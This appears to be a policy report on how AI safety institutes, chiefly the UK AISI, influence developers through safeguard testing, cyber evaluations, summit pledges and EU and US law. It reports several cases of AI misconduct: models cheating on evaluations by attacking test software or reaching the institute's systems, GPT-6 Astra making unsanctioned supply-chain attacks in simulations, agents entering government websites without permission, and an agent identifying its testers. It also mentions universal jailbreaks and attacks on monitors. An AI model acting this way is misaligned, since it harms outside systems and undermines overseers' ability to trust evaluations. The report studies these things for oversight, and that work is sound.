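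AISI continued to attack developers' safeguards after the repairs. In February 2026 it announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and in July it described attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally. Anthropic and OpenAI had both concluded in 2025 that ongoing work with the institutes was more productive than a single test before each launch. A tester who already knows the system can find subtler faults, and the developer can fix them when no release is imminent.

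### Dangerous abilities and advice to defenders

Developers want to fix weak safeguards, but a model's ability to break into computer networks is harder to deal with because it also helps customers find and close holes in their own systems. A developer that learns its model has this ability can strengthen the safeguards, limit who may use the model or postpone its release. In 2026 the UK institute published several findings of this kind about named models.

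Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The UK institute tested it on "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The institute also tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack on a cyber range, a simulated company network it called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

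A few weeks later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated attacks, succeeding in two of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported the institute's conclusion that rapid gains in cyber ability were not limited to one company's models. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models, because the first model's three successes are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and GPT-5.5's two with a rate between about 3% and 56%.

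The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs, but made no recommendation to Anthropic about the model. Anthropic had already reached its own view of the danger. According to the research group Epoch AI, the company launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software when it announced Mythos Preview.

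Models soon became too capable for these tests. Mythos Preview had failed on Cooling Tower, the institute's simulation of an industrial control system, but a later version solved it in three of ten attempts, as The Decoder reported. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, explains that the new range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that the institute did not deliberately add a way to break in.

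OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. The earlier GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and the still older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that it had expected the range to hold for much longer.

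AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), according to the abstract, so the results do not show how hard those safeguards would be to get past. The institute had tested only OpenAI's models on the range and planned to test other companies' models later.

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations that the progress of frontier models had changed the risks they face. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarised the NCSC's advice to IT teams as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. The institute's April advice would have been sensible even if nobody had tested Mythos Preview. The NCSC's December advice was more demanding, and the agency tied it directly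 to the test.

The clearest effect of Zero Energy was on another part of the British government. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it had already decided that the model met its own "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. The institute's results supported that rating, but OpenAI made it before they were published.

Advice to defenders can also help against models that no developer can restrict. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early September 2026. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model could match it on those tasks between January and April 2027, whatever safeguards OpenAI uses.

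### Who decided on the delays of 2026

The UK institute had obtained a more worrying result from GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. It tested whether the model would attack outsiders when its only instruction was to complete a cyber evaluation, as other models had done in the August accident. Other AI models simulated the entire scenario, so no real system was at risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that, with its cyber classifiers off, the model attacked forbidden targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker puts malicious code into software that others rely on, and the model did this in 29.2% of simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026).

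OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion. In GPT-6 Astra's system card, the document published with the model to describe its tests and safeguards, OpenAI wrote that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It cited a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of its coding tool, Codex. Both findings may be correct, because a model could behave better during ordinary programming and worse during a hacking exercise, particularly with its classifiers off. A customer who read only OpenAI's account would not have known about the second possibility.

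OpenAI did strengthen the model's safeguards. It reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and said it checked the improvements with its own automated attacks. Crediting the UK institute with any of these improvements would require a record connecting a particular change to one of the institute's reports.

Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI had also paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before release because the model triggered the company's own safety protocols. The institute published its result on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release.

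On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was delaying another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns, although the timing and the shared worry about unauthorised behaviour suggest a connection between the two cases. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would exceed its instructions. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) also described the decision as the company's choice.

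OpenAI already had plenty of its own evidence. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. The institute's finding about GPT-6 Astra may have added to the researchers' concern, but OpenAI did not publicly credit it.

Two months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). Amodei presented this as Anthropic's own decision and said that no incident had prompted it. The delay was a larger sacrifice than a one-day repair, but it is weaker evidence of an institute's influence because the company named no outside finding that led to it.

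There is no well-documented case of a developer delaying or restricting a release because of an institute's finding. This may have happened in private, since developers rarely publish their launch discussions and institutes often promise confidentiality. But companies did explain several costly delays in 2026, and the reasons they gave were internal.

Timing may explain part of this. The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched it. By then a company has usually prepared its customers and its marketing. The company's own researchers see a model months earlier, when a delay would be less disruptive, and can argue with the people who set the launch date. An institute that receives the model after launch has even less chance to affect the release. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before its release, eWeek's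 *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted that the institute would miss the period when the company could still change the safeguards before launch.

### How weak measurement limits influence

A developer can more easily dismiss a test result that it has grounds to dispute, and cheating by the tested model can provide those grounds. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which the UK institute published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. For example, a model told to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a particular practice system might instead search the internet for the answer or attack the testing software.

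The institute used another AI model to read the full record of each run and flag cheating. Its staff refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and compared it with cases they had identified by hand. The monitor could still miss some attempts, so the institute described its figures as minimum estimates. All five models cheated in some of their 475 runs each. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, listed the rates:

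| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

That is about 260 of 2,375 runs. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, so the institute suspected that each company's training methods matter more than ability alone.

Asking the models did not reliably expose the cheating, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. In one faulty test that nobody could have solved, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt did no damage, but the institute wrote that it could have worked against less secure systems.

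These rates count attempts to cheat, and most published scores may be unaffected. The institute reviews the records of its published capability evaluations by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. This review takes time, which is scarce before a launch. In the worst case, cheating can ruin an evaluation, and the institute said that cheating had significantly affected METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberScoop noted that cheating makes it difficult for the institute to verify its own work. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, examined the same problem for the American institute.

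Cheating by a model could weaken an institute's finding. Suppose a company's safety framework requires extra precautions once a model can solve half of a set of 100 cyber tasks. An institute reports that the model solved 54, then discovers that it cheated on eight of them. The remaining 46 are below the threshold, but the model might have solved five of the eight without cheating, which would bring the total to 51. The company could argue for 46 and release the model without the precautions, while the institute could argue for 51. Rerunning the eight tasks with the shortcuts closed would settle the matter, if there were time before the launch.

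Models may also work out who is testing them, and a developer could cite this as another reason to dispute a result. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, as well as one of its human operators, despite measures meant to prevent this.

Tests can also become too easy. Once every leading model can finish a range, the result cannot show a company that its new model is more dangerous than the last one. The institute acknowledged in April that undefended ranges would soon stop separating the strongest models. Zero Energy did separate GPT-5.6 Sol from its two successors, but both successors solved it every time, so it can now separate those two only by speed or cost. A company is less likely to postpone a launch because the same attack has become cheaper.

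The institute has released software to help with some of these problems. One tool, Transect, helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to check closely. Another, optstop, ends tests once an estimate is precise enough and directs more computing power to tests where results remain uncertain. Faster checking could let an institute deliver a result while the developer can still use it.

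### Do institutes lend developers credibility?

Critics argue that companies gain public trust from government testing whatever the tests find. In *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI safety, or just let it write the rules?*, Schwartz pointed out that a government "stamp of approval" would help OpenAI win trust. He warned that the company's lobbying for favourable rules could undermine the US institute's purpose.

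Companies mention the institutes when they describe their good conduct. Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments lists the British and American institutes among its outside evaluators. The entry is accurate but omits the testers' conclusions. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust in our systems". A reader could easily assume that an institute had approved a model when the institute had only spent a few days attacking it and sent the company a list of faults.

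A test result can also support a company's own claims about its product. According to Epoch AI, some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the abilities of its Mythos models, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on many cyber tests without causing a catastrophe. When the UK institute confirmed that Mythos Preview was a step forward, it also told potential customers that Anthropic had a powerful product. But if the institute had kept its results private, organisations trying to defend themselves would have had only Anthropic's claims and the sceptics' doubts to rely on.

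The institutes have answered this charge mainly through how they describe their work. In 2025 the UK institute said it tests safeguards to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. Neither purpose requires it to approve a product, and in 2024 it had said the science was too young to certify a model as safe. Its evaluation of Mythos Preview included the limits of the test alongside the scores. Its report on GPT-6 Astra is a stronger answer, because the institute publicly reported that the model had behaved worse than its predecessors in one respect after OpenAI had described it as better aligned.

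That answer works for results that the institute publishes under a model's name, but it is weaker for tests that stay private or anonymous. In May 2024 AISI published results for five models identified only by colours, so a company could benefit from taking part without the public knowing which faults were in its model. The September 2025 accounts named the companies, but the companies chose which repairs to describe.

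The institutes could answer much of the criticism by publishing a short record for each named model once the developer has had time to fix the faults. The record would include how many faults the testers reported, how many the developer fixed, how many of those fixes the testers checked, and whether the developer changed its release plans. None of this information would help an attacker. A company that ignored most of the findings would have trouble using the institute's name to reassure its customers.

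## Turning summit pledges into practices that developers follow

OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra because the model had triggered the company's own safety protocols. Governments had been asking developers to write rules of this kind since 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI already had one, so the summit did little to bring about that pause. Most of the other signatories did not have one, and what they did next is a good test of whether a summit can change how developers work.

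### Four summits and what followed them

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration. Several companies agreed to let governments evaluate their models, according to techUK (2024), a British trade association. The governments also backed an international scientific report on AI safety, which Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired. The UK institute coordinated the work and announced the interim version in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

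At the Seoul summit, the companies made their commitments and governments agreed to link their institutes, which led to the Network. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also planned to propose shared thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, but they never agreed on any.

The French hosts of the February 2025 summit in Paris gave more attention to investment, jobs and AI in the public interest. Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing statement. A year later in Delhi, developers made new voluntary commitments on data about how people use AI and on testing in more languages.

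| Summit | Main results | Who had work to do afterwards | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration; companies accept government testing | Bengio and the UK institute, on the scientific report | A recurring report; voluntary testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments; agreement to link institutes; plan for shared thresholds | Companies, on frameworks; governments, on thresholds | Published frameworks; the Network; no shared thresholds |
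| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; a foundation called Current AI | The foundation and its donors | Funding for public-interest AI |
| Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration; commitments on usage data and multilingual testing | Companies, on both commitments | Hosts for further summits through 2028 |

The scientific report had a chair, staff and a publication date, whereas responsibility for the thresholds was spread across 27 governments, none of which had to produce a draft. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) traces the wider problem to how governments run the summits. Each host sets its own agenda, and the secretariat is ad hoc. It recommends a more durable secretariat and separate technical meetings, so that growing public participation does not crowd out work on the most advanced models.

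This arrangement weakened the Seoul commitments. Companies had agreed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, but the French government had other priorities and no duty to check whether they did. The summit's closing statement noted the commitments but did not report which companies had met them.

### What companies promised at Seoul

The sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training and before release. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. If they could not do so, they would not develop or release the model. They also promised to assign responsibility internally and to explain publicly how they were carrying out the commitments.

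Each company would choose its own thresholds, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different levels of danger. Signatories also agreed to consider test results from independent evaluators, their home governments and other bodies those governments thought appropriate. That gave the UK institute little basis for insisting that an American company consider its results, even though Britain had co-hosted the summit.

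Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories were not on the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, never signed.

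Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can have prompted at most nine of the twelve. Naver and Magic published theirs within a few months of the summit. Between 3 February 2025 and the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs and xAI issued a draft, which is hard to explain without the deadline.

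The deadline may have changed only when the companies' documents appeared, though. European officials were then drafting a code of practice that would call for similar documents from companies selling in the EU, so Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would probably have had to write something within the year. The case that Seoul made the difference is stronger for smaller companies such as Cohere or G42.

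### Disputes, low marks and rewritten promises

The draft from xAI covered only future models. The company said it would issue a revised version within three months but took about six. xAI met the commitments' deadline only if a draft counts, and the commitments named nobody to decide that.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, called the release experimental, and published its first account of the model's safety tests about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. "Experimental" is a weak excuse because members of the public could already use the model, but again no one had the authority to rule on the dispute.

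The frameworks look similar. METR noted in 2024 that every framework it studied used capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could automate AI research. This overlap is useful to an institute because one test of biological knowledge can inform several companies' decisions.

The twelve frameworks were weak by the standards of other dangerous industries. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the companies received between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Most companies had not said which capabilities would make them pause development, although a promise to stop was the most demanding part of the pledge they had signed.

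Two of the first companies to adopt frameworks have since loosened them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own protections stricter than the rival's. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It replaced that promise with regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals, and argued that one company's pause would achieve little if its competitors carried on.

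Both companies gave competition as the reason, but a joint pledge ought to solve that problem. A company can risk holding back if it believes its rivals will do the same. The Seoul signatories had little reason to believe this, because some strong competitors had not signed and nobody was checking whether the signatories complied.

Not every revision weakened a company's commitments. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. Companies also need to be able to correct thresholds that turn out to measure the wrong thing. Outsiders can more easily tell a correction from a weakening when the company publishes the old and new versions together with its reasons. They can judge the change best if the company makes it before it has a model that would fail the old test.

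### What the British institute and its government added

The UK government was asking for such documents before the institute opened. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, described nine processes that a good safety policy might include. Six came from voluntary commitments that leading companies had made in July 2023. The other three were preventing and monitoring misuse, controlling training data, and "responsible capability scaling", which is close to what the Seoul signatories later promised.

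Some of the advice on capability scaling was specific. A company should define each threshold so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had reached it. It should also set lower buffer thresholds so that precautions are in place before a model becomes dangerous. It should tell the government when a model reaches a threshold, and again after adding safeguards and reassessing the risk, before releasing the model.

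The buffer would help with disputes that cheating by models can cause. The company whose framework requires extra precautions once a model solves 50 of 100 cyber tasks might argue with an institute over whether the true score is 46 or 51. If the company had promised to act at 40, either score would trigger the precautions, and the company would gain nothing by arguing.

The government called its paper a "potential menu" and recommended no particular combination. It had also asked leading companies to publish their own policies in time for Bletchley. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request clearly affected what the companies published that week, but it may not have changed what they did, since Anthropic had issued its framework in September and the others could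 describe practices they already had. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta did not publish frameworks with capability thresholds until the Seoul deadline, more than a year later.

Anthropic and the non-profit that became METR were promoting capability thresholds before Bletchley, so the idea did not start with the government. Officials took up the proposal, which a few specialists favoured, and put it to companies that had not adopted it. At Seoul, the British and Korean governments then set a deadline for adopting it.

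Between the Seoul and Paris summits, the institute helped companies write their safety frameworks. In September 2024 AISI called for submissions to an invitation-only conference on the frameworks, held in San Francisco that November. There, less than three months before the deadline, staff drafting a framework could discuss the work with researchers and with companies that had already written one. The institute may also have commented on drafts in private, but only the companies could say what they changed as a result.

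The institute's researchers were also working on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024 AISI released a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks, and on the day the Paris summit opened it published papers on using safety cases to implement frameworks. A framework might say that a company will release a model only if the risk is acceptable. In a safety case, the company has to lay out the evidence for that judgment and the steps from that evidence to the conclusion, so that a critic can challenge a particular step.

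### Software and guidance

A company or evaluator can adopt a useful tool without signing anything. The UK institute released Inspect, its testing software, in the spring of 2024. Evaluators use it to set up multi-step tests, repeat them on different models, score the answers and keep detailed records. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Over 240 people have contributed to Inspect, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, published in June 2026.

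Apollo Research is the clearest example of an organisation adopting Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. After trying it for three months, Apollo gave up its own software and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. It said Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", especially secure environments for testing agents. METR calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations and has built its own cloud platform on top of it.

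These cases meet a demanding standard of evidence. Apollo Research had a working alternative and dropped it, so it would almost certainly have worked differently without the institute. The account comes from the institute, which chose the examples, but anyone can inspect the code and its list of contributors. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also count the spread of these tools among non-profits as one of the institute's successes.

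However, the organisations in these examples test models and do not train them. Inspect affects developers indirectly, when METR or Apollo Research uses it to examine a company's model. It also makes results easier to compare, since two evaluators can run the same test with the same settings. Inspect does not affect what a company does with a bad result.

The Engineering Playbook covers the equipment and working methods around Inspect, in five layers. "Evaluate" is the testing software. "Isolate" contains a model during a test, with stricter containment for more dangerous work. "Connect" manages and records researchers' use of models supplied by companies. "Run" provides researchers with computers and data, and "Scale" supplies enough computing power to study the largest open-weight models. A new institute could use the whole design or borrow one part. In July the AI Security Institute presented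 the Playbook in Seoul to the other members of the Network.

Less than six weeks after the Playbook appeared, the institute's cyber tests went wrong, and it discovered that it had not followed its own advice to match containment to risk. An organisation that writes good guidance can still fail to apply it when circumstances change, which is a reason for caution about a developer's framework too.

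The American counterpart is NIST AI 800-2, a draft document that the US institute released in January 2026. It offers voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing what to measure to running the test and analysing and reporting the results. Developers publish benchmark scores with nearly every new model, and small choices about prompts, tools or the number of attempts can change a score a great deal. If companies reported those choices in the same way, an institute could compare their claims without repeating every test.

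NIST's guidance can spread without the force of law. Its 2014 Cybersecurity Framework was voluntary for businesses, but federal agencies had to use it from 2017, and many companies came to expect their suppliers to use it. The first real sign that developers had adopted AI 800-2 would be citations in their system cards and changes in how they report results. Even a large number of comments on a draft mainly shows participation, not adoption.

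### The British programme of October 2026

Britain again sought common practices for developers after a summer of incidents with AI agents. On 22 September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* (2026) presented the speech as a bid for international leadership.

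The AI Security Institute described its role in a 12 October post on technical best practice. It wrote that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". It set out the practices and controls it considered most urgent and offered to develop them with industry and technical bodies such as its American counterpart. The resulting best practice could later inform formal technical standards.

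The attention to development is a change from the institute's earlier work, much of which concerned models about to launch. A test shortly before launch cannot prevent harm that a model does during training or internal use.

The institute could not mandate any of this without new powers from Parliament, and if it pressed developers too hard, it could lose access to their models. Ros Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly recommends that the institute promote international standards for safety tools and support outside assessments of developers' practices, without becoming a regulator.

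There is also a scientific reason for restraint. The institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A legal duty to use today's methods could keep developers using them just as they became obsolete. But the same finding can support the opposite policy, because if nobody can show that the methods will work, a government might reasonably want the power to stop a company from relying on them.

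American politics limited the programme's reach. At the same UN session, President Trump said that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*). His administration had been negotiating its own voluntary standards for the release of advanced models since at least July (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). A week after Burnham spoke, Google, Meta and xAI joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in signing the White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

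The accord's four points centre on internal controls and independent audits. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." American developers had now made voluntary promises to their own government, and had less reason to accept stricter ones from the UK institute.

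Developers made new promises in Britain, but the institute did not draft them. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on British and American relations, wrote the text. The principles call for a "human-centred approach" to AI. The institute wants companies to adopt specific controls on how they train their models, which would commit them to much more than signing the principles does. The controls developers adopt, and what they let outsiders check, will show how they have responded to the October programme.

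### Do pledges hold when they become expensive?

The best argument for pledges is that they can take effect quickly. Less than nine months passed between the Seoul summit and the deadline for frameworks. The EU's AI Act was proposed by the European Commission in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years later, in August 2025. Because the abilities of models can change within months, an imperfect rule that applies early may prevent more harm than a good one that applies years later.

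Pledges can also prepare the way for law. Legislators can more easily require a document that leading companies already publish, and companies are less able to call the requirement impossible. METR's 2025 comparison includes guidance from the EU's code of practice and from SB 53, California's frontier AI law, both of which deal with the same kind of framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines how California should put that law into effect. Some supporters of pledges prefer self-regulation to law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomed the White House accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but warned that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

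Critics reply that companies keep their promises until keeping them becomes burdensome. Their best example is Anthropic's change of February 2026, when the company removed its most burdensome promise as competition intensified. The testing pledge from Bletchley has also proved fragile. When the Financial Times reported in 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK institute, an opposition leader raised it with Burnham in the Commons, as AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* recounts. Burnham, who had no breach of law to point to, answered by talking about AI's risks and benefits to national security.

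Companies have sometimes accepted delays or extra restrictions for the sake of safety, which does not fit the critics' account. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections from its framework, although it had not established that the model needed them. OpenAI held up a commercial product when it paused GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, nine months after it had withdrawn the promise that might have required such a delay. But companies have been much less willing to commit to large sacrifices in advance, and rivals and the public can place little reliance on a promise that the company can rewrite.

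A framework also leaves the company to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability and released it anyway. That could be consistent with its framework if the safeguards were adequate, but OpenAI made that judgment itself while wanting to sell the model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's approach, including independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release and a power to stop. Companies promised at Seoul to stop if they could not control the risk, and the committee wants someone other than the company to be able to decide when that point has come.

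Burnham has proposed another international agreement, which he wants the G20 group of large economies to reach in 2027. On 30 November he called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Few governments would object to that principle, so the negotiation will matter mostly for its details. The Seoul summit suggests that a deadline can get many companies to publish a framework. To learn whether companies follow their frameworks, the G20 would have to name a body to check their conduct and give it access to the evidence.

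## Using the force of law

Most institutes ask developers for evidence, but an outside body can also require it by law. After a test, an authority with legal powers can use the result to order a change that the institute could only suggest. The European Union put testing and enforcement in the same office. In the United States, several parts of the government put legal pressure on developers in 2026, and the US institute's tests influenced some of those actions far more than others. The British government promised a law in 2024, but Parliament has not passed one.

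### The European AI Office

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

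The Commission's AI Office supervises these duties. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. If those are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, which can include source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending the Office a formal alert about a model.

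After an evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and under Article 93 it can restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer, including for refusing access to the model, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, but did not propose changing the enforcement date for general-purpose models. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

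The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, tells developers how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework and to give the Office a report on each model's risks, normally by the time of release. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They have two days to send a first report on the worst incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

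Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the 26 companies that had signed the Code by the start of August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The major Chinese developers did not sign either. IBM and Mistral had not published the frameworks they promised at the Seoul summit, and the Code gives the Office a way to request such documents.

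The AI Office seems to have had less early access to the strongest models than the British and American institutes, which have no power to demand it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists those who tested the model's safeguards before its launch in June: the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams. The AI Office is not on the list, and it could not have demanded access because its power to do so began eight weeks after the launch.

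Even now, the Office's powers depend on a model reaching the European market. A developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use, or lends it only to American partners, can argue that much of the Act does not yet apply. The American government may also object to developers sharing new models with foreign governments. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks whether the unpublished American framework for new models prevents such sharing.

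By December 2026, the Office had held its enforcement powers for four months, which is little time to request documents, evaluate a model, hear the company's defence and impose a fine. Its early influence is more likely to come through private requests that developers answer because they know enforcement could follow.

### The American order of June 2026

The American government started with a voluntary plan, but just over nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it forced two of the company's newer models off the market.

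In early May the administration was considering a review system for new models. Ball and Frazier (*Kicking the Tires*, 2026) doubted that the president could make such a system compulsory. The most likely legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden had used in 2023 to require reports on AI tests. The act mainly lets the government put defence contracts first and finance the production of critical goods. It also lets officials collect information from industry, but Ball and Frazier thought that this power did not clearly cover forcing a company to hand over a model.

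They proposed that developers voluntarily give the US institute two or three weeks with a new model before release. If the institute found that the model could threaten important computer systems, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which could then use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. The test result would have legal consequences without restricting the developer.

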